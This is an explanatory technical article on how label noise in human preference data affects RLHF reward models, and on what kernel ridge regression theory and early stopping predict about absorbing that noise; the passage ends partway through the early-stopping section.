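# Early stopping and L2 regularization against label noise in reward models: what kernel regression theory predicts and what experiments show

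## How reward models learn from preference labels, and what counts as noise

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers of AI assistants therefore collect many of these picks, fit a reward model to them, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant (called the policy in this role) so that its responses receive higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

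Preference labels are unreliable because two people often choose differently between the same responses, and one person may choose differently on another day. A reward model with billions of parameters can learn these inconsistencies along with the underlying preferences. Two old statistical remedies are to stop training early and to penalize large parameters (an L2 penalty). How much they help depends on the kind of error in the labels.

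### From one comparison to a loss

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a method that has since become standard. They started from a language model that could already summarize Reddit posts and added a small output layer that returns one number. They then trained the model on pairs of summaries of the same post, usually with one label per pair, in a single pass through the data.

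The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to labels by assuming that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Comparisons can reveal only margins, because adding 5 to every reward changes no probability (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the pair's label.

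If the model gives response A a reward of 1.2 and response B a reward of 0.4, the margin is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator picks A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator picks B. The gradient pushes the margin by the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the prediction, which is 0.31 upward in the first case and 0.69 downward in the second. If 0.69 is also the true probability, the upward push occurs 69% of the time and the downward push 31% of the time, so they cancel on average.

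They cancel over many labels, but this pair has only one. If that label is A, the loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of A grows, reaching 0.007 at a margin of 5. The loss alone does not stop a flexible network from becoming almost certain of A, even though 31 in 100 annotators would have chosen the other response.

This is called overfitting, where the model fits chance variation in its training labels and so predicts new comparisons less accurately than it could. Statisticians divide the error of a fitted model into variance and bias. Variance is how much the learned reward would change if the same people labelled the same pairs again and the model were retrained. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the learned rewards over many such reruns, for instance because the model is too rigid to express the true preference. Overfitting is a problem of variance, and the usual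 remedies reduce variance but add bias.

### The noise in a perfect label

The label y is 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise, and p is the true probability that the annotator picks A. Then y = p + ε, where the error ε equals 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p. The error has mean p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0 and variance p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Labels would be noisy even if all annotators were attentive, had identical tastes, and made choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. On the pair above, they would still choose the response with the lower reward 31% of the time, and the error in each label would have variance 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. This variance peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The amount of noise therefore differs from pair to pair and is largest when the two responses have similar rewards.

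Real pools are not perfect, and their labels are inconsistent for at least four reasons. They differ in whether they leave p alone.

One source of label noise is chance in a single person's choice between close responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, had ten participants judge the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 58.6% when the first verdict had been "slightly better" and 73.9% when it had been "much better". The Bradley-Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but with 29 and 46 comparisons the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Inconsistency of this kind is random label noise in the strict sense, meaning that its deviations from p average to zero if the same comparison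 is repeated.

Careless mistakes look similar but do change p. If an annotator misreads the pair or clicks the wrong button with probability e, the chance of a label for A becomes (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, that is 0.82. Carelessness adds noise and also pulls every probability towards one half, which shrinks the margins but preserves their order as long as e is below one half. Such mistakes aren't rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports discarding 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 44 cases in which a person rated identical content at least 15 points apart, the paper attributes 25 to the annotator having no real opinion.

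The third source is stable disagreement between people. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the short answer and 30% always prefer the long one. A label from a randomly drawn annotator then has the same distribution as a label from a pool in which every annotator picks the short answer 70% of the time. Its deviation from the population average of 0.7 has mean zero and variance 0.21. This is random label noise if the goal is to learn the pool's average preference, but if the goal is to serve the 30%, the average is itself the wrong p. The zero mean also depends on drawing annotators at random. When one annotator labels two thousand pairs, the same preference affects every label, and those errors do not cancel.

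There is good evidence that this source is large. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotations from two human-labelled datasets. Annotators took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, setting aside pairs where the disagreement was slight. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. They identified verbosity in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and outright errors in a response in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error. But these causes are the researchers' own reading of each pair, and nobody asked the annotators to judge the pairs again, so some apparent differences in taste may be momentary wavering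 of the first kind.

The last source of error is biases that most annotators share. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and responses that merely begin well. A shared bias shifts p for everyone. If B is longer and the bias toward length subtracts 1 from the margin of 0.8 in the example, the probability of a label for A drops from 0.69 to 0.45. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of 0.45, so this systematic label error carries over into the learned reward.

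The sources of noise can also mix. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as proof that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of the pattern would appear even if the inconsistent annotators answered at random, because random answers about a plainly harmful prompt average well below the top of the scale. Either way, errors that look random in one person can shift the average of the pool.

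### How often annotators agree

The rate at which labelers disagree gives a rough measure of the total label noise. If a label favors the first response with probability p, two independent labels of the same comparison differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single label. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average noise variance, which can be at most 0.25. This estimate counts stable differences of opinion between labelers as noise and misses any bias they share.

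In the 2020 summarization work, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training corpus and 66.9% of those in a set of news summaries. Recent figures are generally no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts with at least a master's degree compared each pair of long research reports. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators judged which of two dialogue systems would satisfy a user more. *TaP* (2025) covers responses from two different language models to the same prompt.

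| Source | Year | What people compared | Agreement | Implied noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 72% | 0.14 |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Model responses, 300 pairs | close to 80% | 0.10 |
| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | Research reports, 5,651 pairs | 71.4% | 0.14 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | 2026 | Dialogues, 175 pairs, ties left out | 65.1% | 0.17 |
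| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | Same person after three days, 75 repeats | 68.0% | 0.16 |

The last row overstates the noise a little, since a switch to "about the same" counted as a change of mind. Subtracting it from the other rows would not show how much disagreement is stable, because the tasks are too different. Measuring stable disagreement would take repeated labels from several people on the same pairs.

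Much of the spread in the table comes from which pairs were compared rather than who labeled them. Stiennon and colleagues measured 68.6% agreement on pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, but only 60.4% (with a standard error of 5.9 points) when both summaries came from their best policy. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, which are hard to choose between. Lambert writes that developers now prefer to collect comparisons between outputs of the model they are training, so close pairs are probably common in practice too. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so there is little evidence to check this against.

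Measured agreement also depends on how ties are treated. Five annotators compared 120 answer pairs for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other chose a winner. When both annotators chose a winner, agreement was much better, with an average Cohen's kappa (a similar measure) of 0.68.

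Some published agreement figures are far higher, but they were calculated after filtering out labels that disagreed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for over 40,000 comparisons. They had collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best and then dropped the comparisons on which even those three were far apart. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), a similar selection together with human review raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. When Zhang and colleagues put the discarded annotations back, they got 0.389 for the preferences in that dataset. The filtered figures describe the labels that a reward model trains on, but are weak evidence of how often people agree.

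### Why agreement is not a ceiling on the reward

Lv and colleagues make a common mistake when they infer that genuinely ambiguous pairs, rather than a lack of model capacity, account for most of their model's remaining error. They base this on comparing the model's 65.68% accuracy on held-out labels with the 71.4% they call a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels.

Two annotators who each independently prefer a given response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the response more likely to be preferred agrees with the next annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, which is always at least as high as the annotators' agreement rate. In a worked example in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), human raters who are each right 84% of the time agree with each other in about 73% of cases, while a model that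 is right 93% of the time agrees with them in 79%.

For the research reports, agreement of 71.4% would mean p = 0.83 if all pairs were equally hard. The best possible model would then match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts, which is what the test labels record, 92% of the time. The ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate, and it equals 71.4% only in the extreme case where every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss. The model may therefore be 6 points short of the best possible score or 26, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

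Models can agree with annotators more often than annotators agree with each other. In the dialogue study, AI judges agreed with annotators on 76.3% of the pairs without ties, compared with 65.1% between annotators. The 2020 reward model reached 70.8%, compared with 68.6%, but that gap is within the margin of error. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a simulation to isolate the reason. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities given by a logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 items with one noisy label each had an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. The model kept this advantage when the annotators had different thresholds, but lost it when it lacked a variable that influenced their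 judgments strongly enough.

Test accuracy cannot exceed the average, over pairs, of the larger of p and 1 − p, because no model can predict the randomness in individual labels. But more labels give a more precise estimate of p, even though each label is as noisy as before. For the example pair, the standard error of that estimate is 0.46 with one label, 0.046 with 100, and 0.0046 with 10,000. A reward model is rarely trained on the same pair twice, so it averages across different pairs, which share its parameters. This works to the extent that what the model learns on one pair carries over to others.

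A noisy label can even be more useful than a clean one. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the information one comparison adds about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the noise variance. A pair that everybody judges alike adds almost no information about the size of the margin. This may be part of why Stiennon and colleagues did not benefit from cleaning their data. Leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not help. They also found that a majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler, but they still chose to spend their budget on single labels for more pairs.

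All of this holds only for errors with zero mean, and only if training averages them out instead of memorizing them. If we could train the same network twice on the same pairs, once on the labels y and once on the probabilities p, the difference between the two learned rewards on new pairs would be the noise that the model has absorbed. An L2 penalty adds λ times the squared size of the weights to the loss, so training favors a larger margin only if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses an L2 penalty in a logistic regression on about a dozen features, with its strength chosen by cross-validation. Early stopping ends gradient descent before the loss reaches its minimum. The questions are how much of the zero-mean error ends up in the learned reward, how much each method reduces that amount, and how much genuine preference the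 model fails to learn as a result.

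## Kernel ridge regression and its error rates

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number for a new input from the labels of similar training inputs, and an L2 penalty controls how closely the predictions follow those labels. The labels are numbers, such as ratings, rather than choices between two responses. An exact formula gives the difference between training on noisy labels and training on their true averages, so we can calculate how much noise the model absorbs without training it both ways. Kernel methods also serve as a simplified model of neural networks, since very wide networks behave almost like kernel methods when training barely changes their weights, as Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) recount in *Learning between the peaks*.

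### From averages to kernels

Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f* is the true function and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The simplest estimate of f* is the average of all the labels. Its variance is only σ²/n, but it makes the same prediction for every input. A straight line fitted by least squares can only represent a steady rise or fall. A more flexible method predicts a weighted sum of the labels, with more weight on labels whose training inputs are similar to the new input.

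A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures this similarity. For numbers between 0 and 1, one possible kernel is min(x, x′), the smaller of the two. For texts, the kernel could be the inner product of the vectors that a language model computes for them. If we fix x′, the kernel becomes a function of x alone. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of weighted sums of such functions and the limits of these sums.

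Each function in this space has a norm ‖f‖ that measures its roughness. For the kernel min(x, x′) on [0, 1], the space contains functions that start at zero, and ‖f‖² is the integral of the squared slope. The curve sin(πx/2) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has a squared norm of 1.2. The curve sin(19πx/2) has the same amplitude but oscillates almost five times, and its squared norm is 445.

Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f in the RKHS that minimizes

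(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

With a large λ the fit is nearly flat, and with a small λ it follows the individual labels.

This looks like a search over infinitely many functions, but it reduces to n numbers. Any part of f that is perpendicular to the functions k(·, xᵢ) equals zero at every training input, so it increases the norm without improving the fit. The solution must therefore have the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Let K be the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The fitted values are then Ka and the squared norm is aᵀKa. Setting the gradient with respect to a to zero gives

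a = (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

For the kernel min(x, x′), the fitted function consists of straight segments that can bend only at training inputs.

### A filter factor for each eigenvector

The fitted values at the training inputs are ŷ = Sy, where S = K(K + nλI)⁻¹. The entries of S depend on the inputs and on λ but not on the labels. If f* also stands for the vector of true values at the training inputs, then ŷ = Sf* + Sε. The term Sε is the difference between the fitted values from noisy labels and those from noise-free labels.

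The matrix K/n has n perpendicular eigenvectors uⱼ of length 1, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Each eigenvector has one entry for each training input, so it describes a pattern across the training set. For the kernel min(x, x′) and evenly spread inputs, these patterns are close to sine waves, and waves that oscillate faster have smaller eigenvalues.

Any list of labels is a sum of these patterns, with pattern j present in the amount uⱼᵀy. Multiplying uⱼ by K scales it by nμⱼ, and multiplying it by (K + nλI)⁻¹ divides it by nμⱼ + nλ. The factor n cancels, so the fit keeps the share

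hⱼ = μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ)

of pattern j. This is the filter factor. It is close to 1 if μⱼ is much larger than λ, equals one half if μⱼ = λ, and is close to 0 if μⱼ is much smaller. Some works, such as *Data-driven calibration of linear estimators with minimal penalties* (2009), use the eigenvalues of K instead of K/n and therefore have nλ in place of λ.

The filter helps because noise and signal are spread differently over the patterns. Independent noise has the same variance σ² along every eigenvector, while a smooth function lies mostly in patterns with large eigenvalues. Let θⱼ = uⱼᵀf*/√n. The sum of the θⱼ² is the average of f*² over the training inputs, and the sum of the θⱼ²/μⱼ is at most ‖f*‖². A function with a small norm therefore has very little weight on patterns with tiny eigenvalues.

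On average over the noise, the fit reproduces hⱼθⱼ of component j and misses the rest, which is λθⱼ/(μⱼ + λ). The noise along the same eigenvector passes through with its variance multiplied by hⱼ². The average squared distance between the fitted values and f* is therefore the sum of two terms:

squared bias = Σⱼ (λ / (μⱼ + λ))² θⱼ²

variance = (σ²/n) Σⱼ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))²

Bach (2012), in *Sharp analysis of low-rank kernel matrix approximations*, states the squared bias and the variance in matrix form, and these expressions are exact for every n and λ. Increasing λ raises every nonzero term of the squared bias and lowers every nonzero term of the variance.

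We can also bound the squared bias using only the norm of f*. The quantity (λ/(μ + λ))²μ is largest at μ = λ, where it equals λ/4, so the squared bias is at most λ‖f*‖²/4.

### Degrees of freedom

Fitted value i is Σⱼ Sᵢⱼyⱼ, and the weight on its own label is Sᵢᵢ. If that label is too high by 1, the fitted value is too high by Sᵢᵢ. The diagonal entry is therefore the share of its own noise that a fitted value takes up. The average of these shares is the trace of S (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by n. Since the trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, it follows that

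df = Σⱼ μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ), and the average share of own noise is df/n.

The number df is called the degrees of freedom, a use of the trace that Wahba introduced in 1983, according to *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (2013). The name comes from simpler methods, where df counts parameters. A plain average gives each of the n labels a weight of 1/n in its own fitted value, so df = 1, and a straight line has df = 2. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) also covers averaging the labels of the k nearest training inputs, counting the input itself. Each label then has weight 1/k in its own fitted value, so df = n/k.

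If all the eigenvalues are positive, the df of ridge regression equals n at λ = 0, where the fit reproduces every label, including its noise, and falls continuously to zero as λ goes to infinity.

The share can vary widely between inputs. The prediction at an input with few similar neighbors depends more on that input's own label than the prediction at one in a crowded region. Bach notes that the largest share may be well above the average when the data contain outliers, but in Bach's experiments the degrees of freedom computed from the largest share stayed within a factor of 2 of the usual ones.

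Degrees of freedom also determine how much the training error understates the error on new labels. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, define them for any fitting method as the sum of the covariances between each label and its fitted value, divided by σ². For ridge regression this is again the trace of S. If people label the same inputs a second time, the fitted values are correlated with the noise in the original labels but not with the noise in the new ones. Expanding the squares shows that the expected squared error on the new labels exceeds the training error by 2σ²df/n. This result, which Patil and colleagues attribute to Efron, holds for any fitting method.

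The sum in the variance formula is smaller than df because its filter factors are squared. Some authors, including Bach, call this sum the degrees of freedom instead. It measures all the noise in a fitted value, including noise from other inputs' labels, whereas df measures how strongly a fitted value follows its own label.

### An example with 1,000 labels

In an example with n = 1,000 labels, the noise variance is σ² = 0.25, which is the variance of a yes-or-no label when annotators are evenly split. If the eigenvalues are μⱼ = 1/j² and λ = 0.01, the filter factor is 1/(1 + 0.01j²). This is 0.99 for the first pattern, 0.5 for the tenth, 0.04 for the fiftieth and 0.0001 for the last.

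These factors add up to 15.1 degrees of freedom. On average, a fitted value therefore picks up 15.1/1,000, or about 1.5%, of the noise in its own label, roughly as much as if it were the mean of 66 neighboring labels. An error of 0.5 in one label typically moves that label's fitted value by less than 0.01. The squared factors add up to 7.4, so the variance is 0.25 × 7.4/1,000 = 0.0018.

With λ = 0.0001, the filter factor doesn't fall to one half until the hundredth pattern. The fit now has 147 degrees of freedom, and each fitted value contains 14.7% of the noise in its own label, as it would if it were the mean of about seven labels. The variance rises to 0.0195. The training error would be 0.073 lower than the error on new labels for the same inputs, compared with 0.008 lower for λ = 0.01.

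The table adds the largest possible squared bias for functions with ‖f*‖ ≤ 1.

| λ | Degrees of freedom | Share of own noise | Variance | Largest squared bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0005 | 0.0249 | 0.0254 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 1.5% | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| 0.001 | 48.2 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.0002 | 0.0063 |
| 0.0001 | 146.6 | 14.7% | 0.0195 | below 0.0001 | 0.0195 |

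The sum of the noise term and the bias term is smallest, at 0.0039, when λ is about 0.005. Raising λ to 0.1 leaves very little noise in the fit but may lose much of f*.

These figures describe the error at the training inputs. For new inputs drawn from the same distribution, *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) derives two corrections for large samples. The effective λ is somewhat larger than the chosen one, and the error is multiplied by a factor that grows without bound as the degrees of freedom approach n. In the example, this factor is about 1.01 for λ = 0.01 and 1.08 for λ = 0.0001. The simple formulas are therefore good approximations when the degrees of freedom are a small fraction of n.

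### The fastest possible rate

How fast the error falls as n grows depends on how fast the eigenvalues decrease. The capacity condition is the assumption that μⱼ is proportional to j^(−2α) for some α > 1/2. A larger α means that the RKHS contains only smoother functions. The example has α = 1, as does the kernel min(x, x′) with evenly spread inputs.

Under this condition, the filter factors are above one half until j^(−2α) falls to λ, which happens at about j = λ^(−1/(2α)). Both versions of the degrees of freedom are therefore of this order, and the variance is of order λ^(−1/(2α))/n. The bound on the squared bias is proportional to λ. The two are of the same order when λ is proportional to n^(−2α/(2α+1)), and the total error then falls as

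n^(−2α/(2α+1)).

No method can improve on this exponent for every function in the class. The minimax rate is the speed at which the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve over a class of functions falls as n grows. Caponnetto and De Vito proved in 2007 that ridge regression with a suitable λ attains this rate for functions whose RKHS norm is below a fixed limit. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2024) restates the result. *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)* (2017) contains a corrected proof in which λ is proportional to (log n/n)^(2α/(2α+1)) for this class, which makes λ larger by a logarithmic factor.

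The lower bound comes from constructing many functions that are too similar for the data to distinguish. Let each of the first d components θⱼ be either +σ/√n or −σ/√n. An estimate of θⱼ from the labels has noise with standard deviation σ/√n, as large as the component itself. Any method will therefore get a sizeable fraction of the signs wrong, and its total squared error will be of order dσ²/n.

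The norm limits d because the sum of the θⱼ²/μⱼ, which is of order (σ²/n)d^(2α+1), has to stay below 1. The largest possible d is therefore about (n/σ²)^(1/(2α+1)). Substituting this into dσ²/n gives an unavoidable error of order (σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+1)), the same power of n that ridge regression achieves. In the example, d is about 16, close to the 15 degrees of freedom at λ = 0.01.

Yang, Pilanci and Wainwright (2015), in *Randomized sketches for kernels*, turn this idea into a proof for Gaussian noise. They draw a number of functions at random that grows exponentially with d, and show that, with positive probability, all of them have a small norm and lie well apart. An accurate estimate of f* would reveal which of these functions produced the labels. They bound the information that the labels contain about which function it was, and use Fano's inequality to show that this is too little to identify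 the function reliably.

For α = 1 the error falls as n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. If we raise n in the example from 1,000 to 8,000 and lower λ from 0.01 to 0.0025, the sum of variance and largest squared bias drops from 0.0043 to 0.0011. The squared error of a simple average would fall further, to an eighth. Kernel regression gains less because it uses part of the new data to learn finer detail. The degrees of freedom double from 15 to 31 while the number of labels grows eightfold, so the variance falls to a quarter. The average share of a label's own noise that the fit reproduces also falls to about a quarter, from 1.5% to 0.4%.

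Some other kernels have faster rates. Yang and colleagues show that a kernel for polynomials of degree D has at most D + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, which leads to an error of order σ²(D + 1)/n. The Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity by a bell curve, has eigenvalues that fall faster than any power of j and an error of order σ²/n times the square root of log(n/σ²). This is close to the rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters. These faster rates apply to much smaller classes of functions, and they no longer hold if f* is rougher than the class allows.

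### Saturation

The true function f* may also be smoother than membership in the RKHS requires. The source condition with parameter s assumes that the sum of θⱼ²/μⱼˢ is finite (strictly, using the kernel's eigenvalues and the components of f* over the whole input distribution). Setting s = 1 gives the RKHS itself. A larger s means that f* has smaller components along the patterns with small eigenvalues, and s < 1 allows some functions outside the RKHS. The minimax rate becomes n^(−2αs/(2αs+1)), so the error should fall faster with n when f* is smoother.

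Ridge regression benefits from this only up to s = 2, a limit theorists call the saturation effect. For a pattern with a large eigenvalue, the missing share λ/(μⱼ + λ) is close to λ/μⱼ. Even the smoothest part of f* loses this share, so the squared bias cannot fall faster than λ². Reducing λ would shrink this share but fit more noise along all the other patterns.

In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose that f* consists only of the first pattern, with θ₁ = 1. If we knew this, we could estimate θ₁ alone with a squared error of σ²/n = 0.00025. Ridge regression with the best λ, about 0.02, has an error of 0.0016, more than six times as large. Most of that error is noise from patterns that f* does not contain.

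Theorists had conjectured for decades that the limit is real, not a result of loose bounds, and Li and colleagues proved it. If s ≥ 2 and f* is not zero, the error of ridge regression falls no faster than n^(−4α/(4α+1)) for any choice of λ that tends to zero. They assume noise that doesn't vanish and a mild continuity condition on the kernel.

They also measured the effect in simulations with the kernel min(x, x′) and a sine wave as f*, which satisfies the source condition for every s. They set λ to the value that would be best for an assumed s, averaged the error over 100 runs for each n, and fitted an exponent to the decline in error as n grew. For one of the sine waves, the exponent was 0.76 with s = 1.5 and 0.80, exactly the predicted maximum, with s = 2. It fell to 0.62 with s = 3, because a larger assumed s makes λ, and therefore the bias, shrink more slowly as n grows. Gradient descent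 stopped at the matching time reached 0.83 with s = 3, because its filter does not have the 0.80 limit.

A smoother kernel can also avoid saturation, because s measures the smoothness of f* relative to the kernel. In simulations, Bach estimated a very smooth f* with three kernels. With α = 1 the error fell as n^(−0.8), and with α = 4 it fell as n^(−0.94), the best possible rate for that function. The predictions got worse with α = 8, which should in theory have done equally well, because the λ it needed was so small that it reached the limits of machine precision.

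Saturation can begin at a smaller s when the inputs have many dimensions. *Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs on a sphere whose dimension grows with n. In this setting, ridge regression is minimax optimal for s up to 1, but for any larger s it is suboptimal at some ratios of sample size to dimension.

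### What the theorems assume

The theorems require label errors to have mean zero at every input. If the labels have a systematic error b(x), the method estimates f* + b, and the bias and variance formulas measure the distance to f* + b instead of f*.

The samples must also be independent. Bach's variance formula, which allows for correlated noise, shows why. Suppose the 1,000 labels in the example share one random error that follows the first eigenvector and has the same average variance of 0.25. The filter keeps 99% of this error, so the variance is 0.245 instead of 0.0018, and adding more labels with the same shared error does not reduce it. An annotator who labels much of a dataset can introduce a similar shared error through their tastes.

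The same rates can hold when the noise is not Gaussian and is larger for some inputs than others. Earlier proofs assumed that large errors are extremely rare. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (Mollenhauer, Mücke et al., 2025) shows that noise with a bounded third moment gives the same rates with the same choice of λ, although more data may be needed before the rates apply. Labels of 0 or 1 meet this condition because no error can exceed 1. Their noise variance is at most 0.25, so using σ² = 0.25 in the variance formula gives an upper bound.

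The assumptions about the kernel are harder to check. Mollenhauer and colleagues require the kernel to be bounded and f* to lie in its RKHS, and their optimal rate also depends on power-law decay of the eigenvalues. Talwai and Simchi-Levi (2022), in *Optimal Learning Rates for Kernel Ridge Regression with a Fourier Capacity Condition*, point out that this decay depends on the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown. They replace the decay assumption with a condition on the kernel's Fourier spectrum and prove minimax rates even for f* outside the RKHS. Such functions require more data to learn. With α = 1 and s = 0.5, the minimax rate is n^(−1/2), so eight times the data reduces the error only to about a third.

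When the inputs have many dimensions, the eigenvalues may not follow a power law. Rizzi and colleagues study polynomial kernels on d-dimensional Gaussian inputs. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, learning the part of f* that is a polynomial of degree m takes on the order of dᵐ samples, or a million for d = 1,000 and m = 2. The number falls to d^(m(1−a)) if the variance along the j-th direction declines as j^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, and f* depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. With a = 0.5, a thousand samples would be enough, up to a constant factor. If a > 1 and f* is smooth enough, the error follows the classical rates again. The same kernel can therefore learn quickly on one set of texts and very slowly on another.

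The optimal rates hold only for a well-chosen λ. The theory gives λ only up to a constant and in terms of α and s, which are unknown for real data. In the example, doubling the best λ raises the worst-case error by about a tenth, but λ = 0.0001 makes it five times as large. People usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest squared error on held-out labels. These labels can be noisy too, because independent noise with mean zero adds the same amount to the expected error of every candidate.

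## Early stopping as an alternative to the ridge penalty

Stopping gradient descent on the squared error early can limit the effect of label noise without a penalty. If gradient descent runs long enough, it usually fits every label, including the wrong ones. Before that, its fits closely resemble those of ridge regression with a λ that shrinks as training continues, so choosing when to stop is similar to choosing λ. Mathematicians have used this idea since the 1970s to solve ill-conditioned linear equations, under the name Landweber iteration.

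### The filter of gradient descent

Suppose training starts at f = 0 and minimizes (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² with step size η. Each step adds (η/n)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) k(·, xᵢ) to f for every training input, which moves the predictions at that input and at similar ones towards the label. At the training inputs, a step changes the fitted values from ŷ to

ŷ + η(K/n)(y − ŷ).

The matrix K/n multiplies the part of y − ŷ along the eigenvector uⱼ by μⱼ, so each step closes a fraction ημⱼ of the gap between the fit and the labels in that pattern. After m steps, (1 − ημⱼ)ᵐ of the gap remains. The filter factor is therefore

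hⱼ = 1 − (1 − ημⱼ)ᵐ.

It rises steadily from 0 towards 1 if η is at most 1/μ₁. With small steps, only the training time t = ηm matters, and twice as many steps of half the size give almost the same fit. In the limit of infinitely small steps, which theorists call gradient flow, the filter factor becomes

hⱼ = 1 − exp(−tμⱼ).

If the step size changes during training, t is the sum of all the steps. If the step size shrinks as 1/m² at step m, t never exceeds about 1.64 times the first step, however long training runs, so weak patterns stay unlearned even without early stopping. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, derive the exact training path for arbitrary schedules and prove that stopping early lowers the error under many common schedules, but not all.

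Gradient descent fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. In the example with 1,000 labels, noise variance 0.25 and eigenvalues μⱼ = 1/j², a step size of η = 0.5 fits half of the first pattern in one step. Fitting half of the tenth pattern takes 138 steps, half of the fiftieth about 3,500, and half of the last about 1.4 million. Because a smooth f* lies mostly along the first few eigenvectors and the noise does not, early steps learn mainly f*, while later ones add mostly noise.

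The error at the training inputs is again a sum of two exact terms:

squared bias = Σⱼ exp(−2tμⱼ) θⱼ²

variance = (σ²/n) Σⱼ (1 − exp(−tμⱼ))²

Training longer lowers the squared bias and raises the variance. Setting t = 1/λ makes the two methods comparable.

| Eigenvalue μ | Ridge filter factor | Gradient flow filter factor | Ridge penalty with the same effect as gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10λ | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.0005λ |
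| λ | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58λ |
| 0.1λ | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.95λ |

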